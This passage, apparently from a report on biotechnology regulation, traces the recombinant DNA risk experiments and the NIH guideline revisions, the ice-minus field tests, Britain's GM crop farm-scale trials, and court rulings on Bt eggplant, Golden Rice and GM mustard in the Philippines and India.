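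The second set used a bacterial virus called lambda to carry the DNA. Lambda with a single copy of the polyoma DNA was harmless to mice, but lambda with two copies joined end to end could infect them when injected. The likely reason is that polyoma DNA is a closed circle, which scientists have to cut open to insert into another molecule. The cut interrupts the sequence of a single copy, but two copies in a row contain a complete, uninterrupted sequence from which an animal cell can re-form the circle.

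Even these double copies were far less infectious than polyoma virus. Rowe, Martin and colleagues concluded that putting the viral DNA into *E. coli* K-12 reduced its biological activity by many orders of magnitude.

In *Nature* in December 1979, Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon drew a different conclusion from the same data. They pointed to the double copies and argued that the experiments had revealed a new route of infection. Polyoma DNA does not travel inside a bacterial virus in nature, but in the experiments it had done so and had then infected a mammal.

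The reply to them was that cloning a tumour virus's DNA in K-12 was safer than the research laboratories were already doing, because anyone who studies such a virus in the ordinary way handles the whole virus, which spreads much more readily than any of the recombinant forms. This is convincing for polyoma, but it does not fully answer the objection, since cloning could give a virus a new route to an animal or tissue it cannot normally reach. The two sides were judging the results by different standards. One side asked whether cloning made a known virus more dangerous, and the other asked whether it could produce any infection at all. Agreeing on a decision rule before the experiments would have required choosing between these standards.

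The experiments also tested only one type of feared harm. They could not show what would happen if a bacterium received a gene for a toxin or a hormone, or if scientists used a hardier host. But they replaced a conjecture about tumour viruses with measurements, without exposing anyone outside the laboratory to the risk.

### Could the laboratory strain live in the gut?

Many of the other feared accidents depended on K-12 being able to settle in people and cause disease. In June 1977 the NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to bring together old and new evidence on this point. Specialists in infectious disease, who had given little advice on the original guidelines, took a leading part. Talbot reports a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.

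This consensus drew on different evidence from the polyoma experiments. To cause an epidemic, a gut bacterium has to colonise the intestine, compete with the microbes already there, damage its host and spread to other people. K-12 had spent half a century in laboratories and did several of these things poorly, and a single foreign gene was unlikely to supply everything it lacked. Much of this evidence already existed in 1975. Two British scientists presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the participants had little time to consider the evidence.

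After the workshop, tests by the microbiologist Stuart Levy found that weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than scientists had predicted. Critics noted that these tests did not cover gene transfer from the strains to the oxygen-avoiding bacteria that dominate the human gut. Other NIH-funded tests found that *E. coli* survived longer than expected in sewage plants and on laboratory benches. Survival alone does not make a bacterium harmful, but biological containment depended on these strains dying quickly outside the laboratory. At an NIH conference in August 1979, participants suggested repeating the tests with wild strains. If these hardier strains did not pass on the foreign DNA, scientists could be more confident that the weakened ones would not.

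### How the guidelines were relaxed

The first general revision took effect in January 1979. It lowered containment for most experiments, exempted those that seemed least hazardous and created a procedure for making further changes. Anyone could now propose an amendment. The NIH published each proposal for comment, its advisory committee debated it in public, and a responsible official made the final decision. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public health or the environment. Talbot counts about one modification every three months from then until 1982, and Johnson records the main ones.

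| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1980 | Lower physical containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many researchers now had to notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host organisms, and less notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with prior review for certain experiments |

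The 1982 version of the guidelines was a compromise. In 1981, David Baltimore, who had helped to call the 1974 moratorium, and Allan Campbell proposed that the guidelines become a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for mandatory guidelines instead.

Talbot credits risk-assessment experiments with providing some of the scientific support for these changes, but the dates suggest that the polyoma results did not start them. The advisory committee began its revision in January 1977 and published a draft that September, while the government was still holding up the polyoma experiment. The finished revision took effect two months before the *Science* papers appeared. Expert opinion had already shifted by then. In October 1977, one of the scientists who had asked for the moratorium wrote that three years of experience and closer analysis had changed their assessment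 of the risks.

The polyoma results could have had more influence on the treatment of K-12. In September 1979, six months after they were published, the committee voted for a broad exemption. The NIH's change in January 1980 was narrower, since it still required researchers to notify a local committee. The full exemption followed in 1981, after representatives of the local committees wrote to request it.

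Meanwhile, ordinary research under containment had produced unplanned evidence about safety. Biologists using recombinant DNA discovered that the genes of animals and plants often contain long interruptions, which their cells remove before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this, so a random piece of animal DNA in *E. coli* will seldom produce a working protein. This made one of the dangers discussed at Asilomar much less likely. By 1983, Talbot could cite millions of bacterial clones in thousands of laboratories without a demonstrated hazard. This record could not rule out rare accidents, and it did not cover the experiments people had avoided.

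Commercial interest grew during these years. Scientists had made bacteria produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon, and in June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. The guidelines did not bind companies, but companies could comply voluntarily, and they brought their projects to the NIH committee. In December 1979 the committee spent much of a morning on a plan to send cloned fragments of foot-and-mouth disease virus from an isolated government laboratory to the company Genentech, near San Francisco. Opponents of the K-12 exemption complained that organised letter-writing and impatience with paperwork had more influence than the experiments, which they found far from reassuring.

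Some historians also doubt that the policy simply followed the facts, because considerable uncertainty remained when most of the controls ended. The most plausible reading is that evidence and expert reassessment led to the controls being relaxed, while commercial and professional pressure affected how quickly this happened. Business interests alone cannot easily explain the first relaxation, which came before most of the commercial successes. The later exemptions are harder to attribute, because the data, the pressure and an uneventful safety record all favoured them.

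### Ice-minus: the first authorised release

The original guidelines said that nobody should yet deliberately release recombinant organisms into the environment. The first proposal to test engineered bacteria outdoors despite that restriction came from the University of California at Berkeley. Certain bacteria that live on leaves carry a protein around which ice crystals form, so plants covered in them freeze more readily. Steven Lindow and Nicholas Panopoulos deleted the gene for this protein. They hoped that spraying the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria on crops would crowd out the natural ones and reduce frost damage.

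In 1983 the NIH approved a small field test that would apply the bacteria to a row of potatoes in northern California. The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, sued, arguing that the agency had not properly examined the environmental effects. In May 1984 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the test in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. The court considered whether the NIH had followed environmental law, and said it was not competent to decide the scientific questions.

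As indirect evidence of safety, the Berkeley scientists argued that similar bacteria already occurred in nature and that outdoor experiments with chemically produced mutants had done no harm. But the NIH's approval did not include information to support its conclusion that the release was safe. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) therefore kept the Berkeley test on hold until the agency had made an environmental assessment. According to Pink Sheet's *NIH Map Review Industry DNA Proposals*, the decision also lifted the lower court's general ban on NIH approvals of such releases. This was a serious delay but not a deadlock, because the NIH could write the assessment from existing evidence without first releasing the bacteria.

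Meanwhile, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences obtained a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test similar bacteria. In March 1986 a court heard a challenge to the permit in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (Hogan, 1986) and found the permit lawful (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). But the agency suspended it after learning that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof in Oakland. The company had skipped a stage of testing, and staged testing relies on testers to stay within each stage.

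The outdoor tests finally took place in April 1987. The company sprayed strawberry plants at Brentwood, California, and a few days later the Berkeley scientists treated potatoes at Tulelake, near the Oregon border. Vandals uprooted plants at both sites. The altered bacteria reduced frost damage on the potatoes, and monitoring found very few of the bacteria beyond the plots.

These results showed how far the bacteria spread locally and whether the treatment worked. Opponents had also suggested that replacing ice-forming bacteria over large areas might affect rainfall, because such bacteria can help form ice in clouds. A few rows of potatoes could not test this, and no company brought the engineered strain to market, so farmers never used it on a large enough scale to do so.

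## Britain's farm-scale trials of genetically modified crops, 1999–2005

The problem of scale that limited the ice-minus tests came up again in the late 1990s with genetically modified (GM) crops, and the British government paid for trials large enough to deal with it. Seed companies had engineered beet, maize and oilseed rape (canola) to survive a broad-spectrum herbicide, which kills most plants. Farmers could wait until the crop was growing, then spray the whole field to kill the weeds without harming it.

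Ecologists feared that this would kill too many weeds. Many insects live on weeds, and farmland birds eat both the insects and the weed seeds. British fields had already lost much of this wildlife as farmers switched to autumn-sown cereals and used more herbicides, according to *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* by Squire, an ecologist who helped to run the trials. Beet and oilseed rape, which farmers grow between years of cereals, gave broad-leaved weeds one of their last chances to set seed. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, and the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) worried that the new crops would remove that chance.

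Small plots could not settle whether the crops would cause ecological harm. Plot experiments suggested that the added gene itself had little or no ecological effect, so any harm would come from how farmers sprayed whole fields, in all kinds of weather and soil. Squire notes that countries already growing these crops had done no large-scale studies of their ecological effects.

### Industry waits while the government tests

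Britain had no ban to lift in this case. Several of the crops had cleared most of the regulatory hurdles to commercial growing, according to *An introduction to the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops*. Without a new arrangement, farmers might have planted them before anyone had measured their effect on wildlife.

In March 1999 the prime minister, Tony Blair, told Parliament that officials were asking the biotechnology industry to wait for the results of farm-scale trials (Hansard 1999). The companies had already accepted a one-year delay. The Independent reported that in November they agreed to three more years, which gave English Nature the four-year moratorium it had called for, and that this call had initially annoyed Blair.

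The environment minister, Michael Meacher, set out the terms of the agreement in Hansard (2001). Nobody would plant the crops widely for the market until the trials were complete, and the companies would seek no direct commercial benefit from the trial plantings. The agreement covered even the maize, which already had consent for sale across the EU. Trial plantings were limited to 20 to 25 fields per crop per year, according to Hansard (2000).

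The agreement avoided a deadlock because it exempted the trials that would produce the evidence. It also had an end point, since the companies had promised to wait only until the trials finished, whatever the results. But it did not specify how large a loss of weeds would be too large, or what ministers would do if results differed between crops.

### Splitting the fields

The government hired three research institutes to carry out the Farm Scale Evaluations, and a steering committee of outside scientists supervised the work. According to edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year's UK trials*, the committee included the RSPB's head of conservation science and an English Nature specialist, so organisations that had warned about GM crops had a say in the design.

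Researchers divided each field in two and chose at random which half would get the GM variety. On that half, farmers used the herbicide as the manufacturers recommended. They grew a conventional variety on the other half and managed it in the usual way. Fields differ greatly in how many weeds they have, and comparing two halves of the same field removes much of that difference. The researchers did not try to standardise soil, weather or farming style, because they wanted to know what would happen on ordinary British farms.

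The team needed many fields because of all this variation. After reviewing earlier data, they concluded that they would need 60 to 75 sites per crop to detect an effect. Perry, Rothery and colleagues (2003), in *Design, analysis and statistical power of the Farm-Scale Evaluations*, calculated that about 60 fields per crop over three years would be enough for valid conclusions. The spring-sown trials had more than three times as many replicates as any of 82 comparable ecological experiments. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, a later study that reused the data, lists 66 fields of beet, 55 of maize and 66 of spring oilseed rape.

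In the published results, the 95% confidence interval for weed seeds in the soil after beet ran from about 15% below the estimate to 16% above it. The trials would therefore very likely have detected a 1.5-fold difference between the two halves of a field in that measurement, although rarer species were harder to count reliably.

Farmers sowed the spring crops in 2000, 2001 and 2002. The researchers analysed the data in secret, and Squire says that neither civil servants nor the heads of the three institutes knew the results. The *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* then peer-reviewed the papers and published them in October 2003. According to FarmingUK's *Farm scale evaluation of GM Crops*, the steering committee would advise ministers on the day of publication, and the results would go to the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), the statutory adviser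 on GM organisms. This order made it harder for ministers or companies to influence the findings before outsiders could read them.

### Fewer weeds in beet and rape, more in maize

In beet and spring oilseed rape, the GM halves had more weeds at first, because farmers had not yet sprayed them, but fewer than the conventional halves after the first broad-spectrum spraying. Heard, Hawes and colleagues (2003) found in *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* that weeds in the GM halves ended up with between one-sixth and one-third of the biomass of those in the conventional halves, and shed correspondingly fewer seeds. In maize, the GM halves had more weeds throughout the season.

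In *Effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant cropping systems on weed seedbanks* (2006), Firbank, Rothery and colleagues followed most of the fields for two more years after farmers had gone back to conventional crops. The table compares each GM half with the conventional half of the same field.

| Crop | Weeds late in the season | Weed seeds in the soil a year after sowing | Two years after sowing |
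|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | One-third to one-sixth of the biomass and seeds shed | 21% fewer | 5% fewer, which could be chance |
| Spring oilseed rape | One-third to one-sixth of the biomass and seeds shed | 22% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Maize | 82% more biomass, 87% more seeds shed | 23% more | 33% more |
| Winter oilseed rape | Broad-leaved weeds: about one-third of the biomass and seeds shed; grasses: about three times the biomass | Fewer broad-leaved seeds | Fewer broad-leaved seeds |

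The winter oilseed rape results came out in March 2005 and were mixed. One of the researchers, in Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap*, attributed this to the herbicide used on the GM halves, which controlled grasses poorly when farmers applied it late. The RSPB's representative on the steering committee doubted that extra grass would help birds.

Timing also explains much of the pattern in the spring crops. Farmers usually spray conventional crops near sowing, so weeds that come up later can survive below the crop and set seed. In beet and rape, the later spraying on the GM halves killed these weeds too. But conventional maize growers mostly used atrazine, which killed more weeds than the GM system did. The differences in weeds affected the animals that ate them, alive or dead, and the predators of those animals.

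These effects were small compared with the differences between types of crop. Chris Pollock, who chaired the steering committee, attributed the results to herbicides in an interview with Walgate for *Mixed results in GM crop trial*. A company could therefore change the effect on wildlife by changing the spraying instructions, without altering the plant. Supporters of the crops said that farmers could make such changes, or compensate for the loss of weeds elsewhere on the farm. Squire doubted that many would do so voluntarily, given how they had adopted earlier herbicides.

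### Protesters and lost plots

Some opponents tried to stop the trials by destroying the crops. In July 1999, 28 Greenpeace volunteers cut down about a sixth of a maize field in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them. The steering committee expected more damage, so it planned enough sites that it could lose some to protesters or to ordinary failures such as seeds not germinating. Squire reports that the researchers lost very little data to the protests. The team went on measuring whatever was left in fields that protesters damaged repeatedly. Some of the farmers suffered physical attacks or damage to their property.

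Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, pointed out to Parliament that if protesters had stopped the trials, the government would have had no evidence about wildlife on which to refuse two of the crops (Hansard, 2004). Anyone who opposed the crops because of wildlife therefore had a good reason to want the trials finished. Opponents who wanted all GM crops banned, whatever their effect on weeds, could reply that they had never asked for that evidence.

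### Were the trials themselves a release?

Critics also objected that growing GM crops in open fields released them into the countryside. The government limited the number of fields, and farmers had to destroy the crops at harvest. These measures worked better for maize than for some other crops. Maize has no wild relatives in Britain, and stray plants or seeds are very unlikely to survive the winter, so researchers could end a maize trial more or less completely.

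Oilseed rape was harder to contain. Squire's colleagues found no distance at which cross-pollination between fields stopped, even after several kilometres. Seeds also remain in the soil, and self-sown plants can persist for more than ten years on disturbed ground. In 2003 the researchers advised against planting conventional rape in former trial fields after only two years, because enough GM plants might come up to exceed the proposed EU limit of 0.5% for GM material from experimental crops. That limit allowed no more than about one stray plant in every two square metres. The government accepted the advice and asked farmers not to sow rape there that year.

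Routine testing had also found small amounts of seed with antibiotic resistance in batches meant for the trials. Squire considered the ecological effect very minor and saw no reason to stop. The critics were right that the rape trials left something behind, but the likely damage was commercial: harvests that farmers could not sell as GM-free. A few dozen fields a year were a tolerable risk for this kind of harm, but a few dozen releases of a self-spreading organism might not be.

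### What the trials left out

In September 2001, well before the results, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, which advised the government, warned that the trials alone could not justify a decision to commercialise. Ministers would also have to consider ethics, economics and agricultural strategy, according to Farmers Weekly's *Farm-scale GM trials not enough* (2001). In Just Food's *Field trials are no basis for [GM] commercialisation*, Greenpeace's chief scientific adviser called the trials a "fig leaf" for the government and wanted them stopped in favour of a wider debate.

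In March 2004 Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee criticised the trials for their limited scope and for failing to measure yields accurately. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked the committee to withdraw its "misleading" criticisms (*Royal Society clashes with UK Parliamentary Committee over farm scale GM trials*, Times Higher Education, 2004). Squire acknowledges that the researchers did not measure yield. They concentrated on crop growth and on the animals that depended on the weeds, because they wanted to explain any change in wildlife. This was a reasonable choice for a trial about harm, but ministers had to look elsewhere for evidence of benefits.

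Studies of gene flow ran alongside the trials, but the long-term effects remained uncertain because each field grew a GM crop for only one year. Extrapolating from two years of data, Firbank and colleagues expect the differences they found after maize and spring rape to increase with each rotation if farmers keep managing the crops in the same way. Members of Parliament raised another slow effect, citing reports that farmers in North America had to use more herbicide as weeds became resistant. Only repeated use on the same fields could reveal this, though a small number of farms might be enough.

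### The atrazine problem

The most serious scientific objection concerned maize. Growers had treated about three-quarters of the conventional halves with atrazine, a herbicide the EU was withdrawing just as the results appeared. GM maize had looked good for wildlife partly because of this comparison. According to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004), the Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison invalid and said the government should permit no commercial planting until the maize was retested.

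Joe Perry, a statistician at Rothamsted Research, led a reanalysis that appeared in *Nature* the same day. It used the conventional maize fields where farmers had sprayed other weedkillers. The Independent reported that wildlife was about 1.5 times as abundant in GM maize as in those fields, an advantage about a third smaller than the trials had first suggested. Perry and his colleagues concluded that losing atrazine would reduce the benefit but not eliminate it.

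One member of the committee objected in Parliament that only four half-fields had been free of triazines, the chemical family that includes atrazine. Beckett answered that the analysis had drawn on about 26 fields managed in different ways. But those four half-fields had more weeds than the reanalysis had predicted for conventional maize in future. If farmers managed their maize the same way, the advantage of the GM crop would be smaller than predicted.

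Beckett also told Parliament that the reanalysis was done by scientists who had not conducted the trials. This was wrong, since Perry had helped to lead the trials' statistical design. The reanalysis had passed peer review and is still the best available estimate, but it was not an independent check. A new trial using the herbicides that replaced atrazine as the comparison would have given a firmer answer, but it would have taken years, and farming practice could have changed again by then.

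### Approval without planting

ACRE gave its advice in January 2004. It concluded that growing the GM beet and rape as in the trials would harm arable weed populations, according to Times Higher Education's *UK government advisors identify adverse environmental effects in GM crop trial* (2004). On 9 March Beckett announced that Britain would oppose commercial growing of both crops anywhere in the EU under the herbicide regimes used in the trials. The government approved one GM maize, Chardon LL, in principle, on two conditions:

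- Farmers could grow it only as in the trials, or in some other way that did not harm the environment.
- The company had to monitor how herbicide use on conventional maize changed after atrazine, and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its EU consent in October 2006.

The first condition required a change to the EU consent, which France had issued on behalf of all member states. Meacher, who had left the government by then, doubted that the other states would agree. Several of them had blocked new GM approvals since 1998 and faced a trade-law challenge for doing so. Beckett also wanted rules to keep GM and conventional crops apart, and said the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for farmers who lost money through contamination. She did not expect planting before spring 2005, which left at most two growing seasons before the consent expired.

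On 31 March Bayer CropScience, which owned the maize Chardon LL, gave up on growing it in Britain. The company welcomed the finding that the maize was safe but complained of "yet another open-ended period of delay", according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. BioWorld reported that Bayer called the crop "economically non-viable" under the government's restrictions. Farmers never grew any of the trial crops commercially in Britain.

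### A scientific answer and a political question

Although the trials bought ministers time, their findings also led the government to oppose GM beet and spring rape, which had been close to approval. This is a strong answer to spiked's *GM crop trials*, a critical article written when the first results appeared. The article puts the cost of the trials at £5.9 million and argues that they were a way for the government to avoid a decision and had done nothing to help it make one.

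The weed counts from the trials removed one objection to GM maize but had no bearing on the others. A government study had found that the available GM crops offered British farmers only small benefits. A government-sponsored public debate in 2003 found widespread unease and little support for early commercialisation, although an independent evaluation suggested that opposition was less widespread than the organisers had reported. One MP argued that there was no reason to approve the maize if there was no demand for it, and Beckett replied that in that case there was no need to ban it either.

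The bargain rested on the assumption that uncertainty about wildlife was what kept the crops off the market. By 2004 the obstacles also included liability, separation from organic farms and distrust of the companies, which more ecological data could not have removed. Ministers could have settled the liability and separation rules during the trials, and Bayer would then have known sooner whether the maize was worth selling.

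The results were also awkward for a policy that regulated GM crops much more strictly than conventional ones. Beckett told Parliament that the best and worst crops for the environment in the trials had both been conventional. The government had far less power over how farmers grew conventional crops, even where the effects on wildlife were just as large.

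## Crop trials stopped by courts and governments: the Philippines, India and the EU

The British agreement kept GM crops off the market but let the trials go ahead. Elsewhere, courts and ministers have sometimes stopped the trials themselves. In the Philippines and India, much of the argument has been about eggplant, which Indians call brinjal. Farmers spray heavily against its worst pest, the fruit and shoot borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the plant. The Indian seed company Mahyco added a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) that makes the plant produce a protein toxic to the caterpillars.

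### A Philippine ban on trials that had already ended

The University of the Philippines Los Baños tested Bt eggplant under containment from 2007 to 2009 and in 2010 obtained two-year permits for field trials. Nobody was allowed to eat the crop, and researchers had to chop, boil and bury whatever they did not need for analysis.

In April 2012 Greenpeace, MASIPAG (a coalition of farmers and scientists) and others asked for a writ of kalikasan ("nature"), a court remedy for large-scale environmental damage. They argued that no independent, peer-reviewed study showed the crop to be safe. They wanted the court to have the plants uprooted and to make officials produce an independent risk assessment and reports on the field tests. The developers replied that the court could not bar the trials as a precaution, because the trials were part of a study of environmental effects.

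The Court of Appeals heard experts from both sides together. The presiding judge asked whether there was "absolute certainty" that the trials had not violated the people's right to a balanced ecology. Flerida Cariño, a toxicologist who supported the trials, could say only that she was "quite certain". No experiment could have provided absolute certainty. In May 2013 the court banned the trials but said other research on the crop could continue.

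The Supreme Court upheld the ban in December 2015, in *International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-Biotech Applications, Inc. v. Greenpeace*. Under Philippine court rules, judges must apply the precautionary principle when there is no full scientific certainty about whether an activity harms the environment. The court read this as moving the burden of evidence onto whoever wants to change the status quo. It considered the case for precaution strongest when harm is uncertain, possibly serious and possibly irreversible, and it found all three conditions here. It noted that the experts disagreed and that genetic contamination in a country so rich in species would be "disastrous and irreversible".

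Most of the harms the court described would come from farmers growing the crop widely and people eating it. The court said little about how a few fenced plots could cause them. Gene-drive developers complain about the same confusion between trials and deployment.

The court's other ground was stronger. Since 2006 a national biosafety framework had required public participation at every stage, but the agriculture department kept using its 2002 rules. Nobody had properly considered whether the trials needed an environmental impact assessment. The environment bureau's legal chief testified that the bureau lacked the money and expertise to evaluate them. The government could correct all of these failures without field data.

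The judges permanently banned the eggplant trials and struck down the 2002 rules. They also froze all new applications to work with GM organisms, even under containment, until the government issued new rules. The freeze could therefore end without evidence of safety, while the judges set no condition for lifting the ban on the eggplant trials. But the legal scholar Vistan (2018) points out that those trials were already over. The university's foundation said they ended in August 2012.

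In July 2016 the court reversed itself in *University of the Philippines Los Baños Foundation, Inc. vs. Greenpeace Southeast Asia*, holding that the case was moot because the trials had finished, the permits had expired and five departments had issued new joint rules. It also noted that finishing a field trial did not entitle anyone to sell the crop, since each stage required separate clearance. The judges now thought a ruling on the merits would "unnecessarily arrest the results of further research and testing". They did not decide whether their earlier reading of the precautionary principle had been wrong, so later judges could use it again.

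Researchers published results from the trials the same year. Borers had damaged almost none of the Bt fruit, and counts of other insects and spiders differed little between Bt and ordinary plots. These counts were direct evidence on one of Greenpeace's objections, that the toxin might harm beneficial insects.

### Golden Rice and "proof of safety"

The next case concerned two crops that had passed every stage. Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Regulators approved it for commercial growing in July 2021 and later approved Bt eggplant. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits. According to Rappler, the order was to last until government agencies "submit proof of safety and compliance with all legal requirements".

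Bautista reports in *CA stops GMO production* that the court relied on the lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. The phrase comes from the Rio Declaration, but the court went further than the declaration by treating uncertainty as enough reason to stop a crop that regulators had already assessed.

The order also covered field testing of the two crops, according to the Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024). Philstar (2024) reported a wider halt on GM organisms in general until agencies had strengthened their risk assessment and monitoring. A court that demands proof of safety and also stops field tests creates two of the three conditions for a deadlock. Other evidence existed, including the earlier Philippine trials and food-safety reviews of Golden Rice abroad, so the third condition depended on what the judges would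 accept. The country's national science academy, NAST PHL (2024), objected to "yet another moratorium".

The appeals court modified its decision in August 2024, and PhilRice, the government institute that developed the Philippine Golden Rice, then asked the Supreme Court to overturn it. That appeal appears to be still undecided in late 2026, so neither crop can be grown commercially. Other GM crops have been approved. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that a rice with extra iron and zinc won approval for commercial growing in April 2026, and that farmers have been allowed to grow Bt maize since 2002. ISAAA promotes GM crops and was a partner in the eggplant trials. It and industry groups now run seminars for Philippine judges, which is unlikely to reassure people who already distrust the developers.

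### India's moratorium on Bt brinjal

India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee, cleared Bt brinjal for commercial growing in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, held public meetings in seven cities and then overruled the committee in February 2010. He imposed a moratorium, to last until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety to the satisfaction of the public and scientists.

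This condition did not forbid trials, but nobody could say when it would be met, because Ramesh did not specify which studies or results would be enough and developers have no way to measure public satisfaction. Since 2011, field trials have also required the consent of the state government, which many states have refused. In 2020 the national regulator cleared trials of a different Bt brinjal in eight states, again subject to state consent. India therefore has a moratorium on use, and trials are legally possible but often cannot go ahead.

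The Supreme Court of India had meanwhile appointed a technical expert committee to advise it in a long-running case about GM organisms. In 2013 most of the committee's members recommended halting field trials until the government had fixed its regulatory system. The court never ordered a halt, but the Philippine Supreme Court cited the recommendation in 2015, reasoning that it was relevant because most farmers in both countries have small farms.

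### Mustard and the missing bee studies

The committee's advice came up again over DMH-11, a mustard hybrid from the University of Delhi. It carries a herbicide-tolerance gene, which its developers say they needed for breeding the hybrid and not for use in farmers' fields. In 2017 the regulator recommended releasing it, but the government did not act. In 2020, according to S&P Global, the agriculture ministry said the university still had to produce complete environmental safety data, especially on beneficial species.

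The regulator planned field demonstrations that would include honeybee studies, then put them off from 2018 to 2021. In October 2022 it approved the environmental release of DMH-11 and scheduled the pollinator studies for afterwards. The following month the Supreme Court told the government not to allow planting for the time being (Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee, *SC orders status quo on sowing of GM mustard*).

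The two Supreme Court of India judges who heard *Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* disagreed in their July 2024 opinions.

- Justice Nagarathna would have quashed the approval. The regulator had not explained why it dropped the bee studies, had ignored the expert committee, and had relied entirely on foreign research. It had also prohibited farmers from using herbicide on the crop without any means of enforcing this. Nagarathna wanted long-term studies, including some across several generations, before any release.
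- Justice Karol would have let the planting continue as field testing under safeguards. Nobody can know how a plant performs outdoors, or whether it is safe there, without growing it outdoors. Karol considered such experiments consistent with the precautionary principle and left the choice of policy to the government.

The judges disagreed partly about whether the crop was in a trial, as Karol thought, or had been released without one, as Nagarathna thought. Nagarathna's criticism about the bees is hard to answer, because no ban had prevented the regulator from running the demonstrations it had planned. Placing hives beside a few confined plots would have answered much of her criticism, and was the type of experiment that Karol defended. Her demand for studies across generations is much harder to satisfy, and could delay the crop for decades.

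Both judges told the government to write a national policy on GM crops, and they referred the disputed approval to a larger bench. That bench scheduled a hearing for April 2025, according to DY365's *Supreme Court Sets April Hearing for Petitions Challenging GM Mustard Approval* (2025). In February 2026 a panel of ministers began reviewing GM food crops, particularly the mustard trials. ChinaTechNews' *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) still described the government as undecided that December. The analysts it quoted blamed weak regulation and poor monitoring of field trials, but thought rising grain prices were improving the crops' prospects.

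Some farmers in India are planting herbicide-tolerant cotton without waiting for approval, and the crop is spreading across the country, according to Hindustan Times' *Why unapproved HTBt cotton production is spreading across India* (2026). This illegal planting exposes the countryside to any risks the crop carries but produces little usable evidence, because farmers have good reason to hide their fields from researchers.

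### Evidence from Bangladesh

In 2013, Bangladesh approved Bt brinjal with the same genetic modification that India had put on hold, and the first farmers planted it in early 2014. This gave India a chance to learn from Bangladesh's experience without allowing the crop to be grown at home.

The best evidence on the crop's benefits comes from a randomised trial in the 2017–18 season. Akhter Ahmed, John Hoddinott and their colleagues, most of them at the International Food Policy Research Institute, recruited about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages in north-western Bangladesh. Farmers in half the villages, chosen at random, received a Bt variety, and farmers in the other half grew the same variety without the Bt gene. Randomising by village prevented the keenest or most skilful farmers from choosing the new crop, which would have made it look better than it was.

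The Bt farmers cut the amount of pesticide they used by more than a third and harvested about 50% more undamaged fruit. Those with long-standing symptoms consistent with pesticide poisoning also reported fewer of them. These results matter for precaution because they quantify the harm of continuing as before. A ban on Bt brinjal also leaves farmers exposed to the sprays that the crop would replace.

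However, the trial measured farming outcomes, while India's moratorium was mainly about long-term safety. The trial did not track whether the Bt gene spread to neighbouring crops or wild plants, or test the effects of eating the fruit for years. One season was also too short to show whether borers would become resistant. Yields and savings may differ in India, where growers use other varieties and face different prices.

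Some of the missing answers could come from Bangladesh, where researchers could sample local varieties near fields that have grown Bt brinjal for several years and test borers from the same districts for resistance. Indian officials would have to say beforehand whether they would accept the findings. Nagarathna, an influential judge, probably would not, since her opinion holds that conclusions about safety and ecology "cannot be transplanted from research conducted in a foreign context". This is reasonable for wild relatives and farming systems that are specific to India, but much less convincing for toxicity, because the protein is equally toxic in either country.

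### What the opponents wanted

More data from Bangladesh would do least to remove the objection about contamination. The Philippine permits relied on a 200-metre strip around each plot to trap pollen. Greenpeace and its allies replied that honeybees can fly four kilometres and that insects pollinate about half of eggplants. If pollen escaped, farmers who save seed could find the gene in their own varieties. SEARICE's *SC Decision against BT Talong, a triumph for Farmers* (2015) argues that farmers depend on the diversity of those varieties as the climate changes. Indian petitioners make a similar argument about mustard, and Nagarathna treated India as a centre of the plant's origin and diversity.

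An escaped gene may be harmless, and it spreads far more slowly than a gene drive, but nobody could be sure of removing it. This supports strict conditions on trials, such as removing flowers, choosing sites far from other eggplants and destroying the crop before it sets seed. The case for banning every trial is weaker, because researchers can measure how far pollen travels only by growing the plants or a close substitute.

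Opponents also distrusted the data. Much of the safety file on Bt eggplant came from Mahyco, the company that developed it. The Philippine regulator had approved nearly all the applications for field trials it received, and the Indian regulator did not publish the full safety file for DMH-11. Even well-run trials by the same developers would not have resolved this distrust. Britain had addressed the problem by hiring independent institutes to run its trials and putting critics on the committee that supervised them.

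Some of the disputes were also about consent. Greenpeace surveyed ten households beside one of the Philippine trial sites and found that they knew nothing about the experiment. City officials in Davao uprooted the plants about three weeks after the trial there began, complaining that nobody had consulted the public. In India, the government approved DMH-11 without consulting the mustard-growing states. Developers could have avoided some of these disputes fairly easily by asking first and accepting that some places would refuse.

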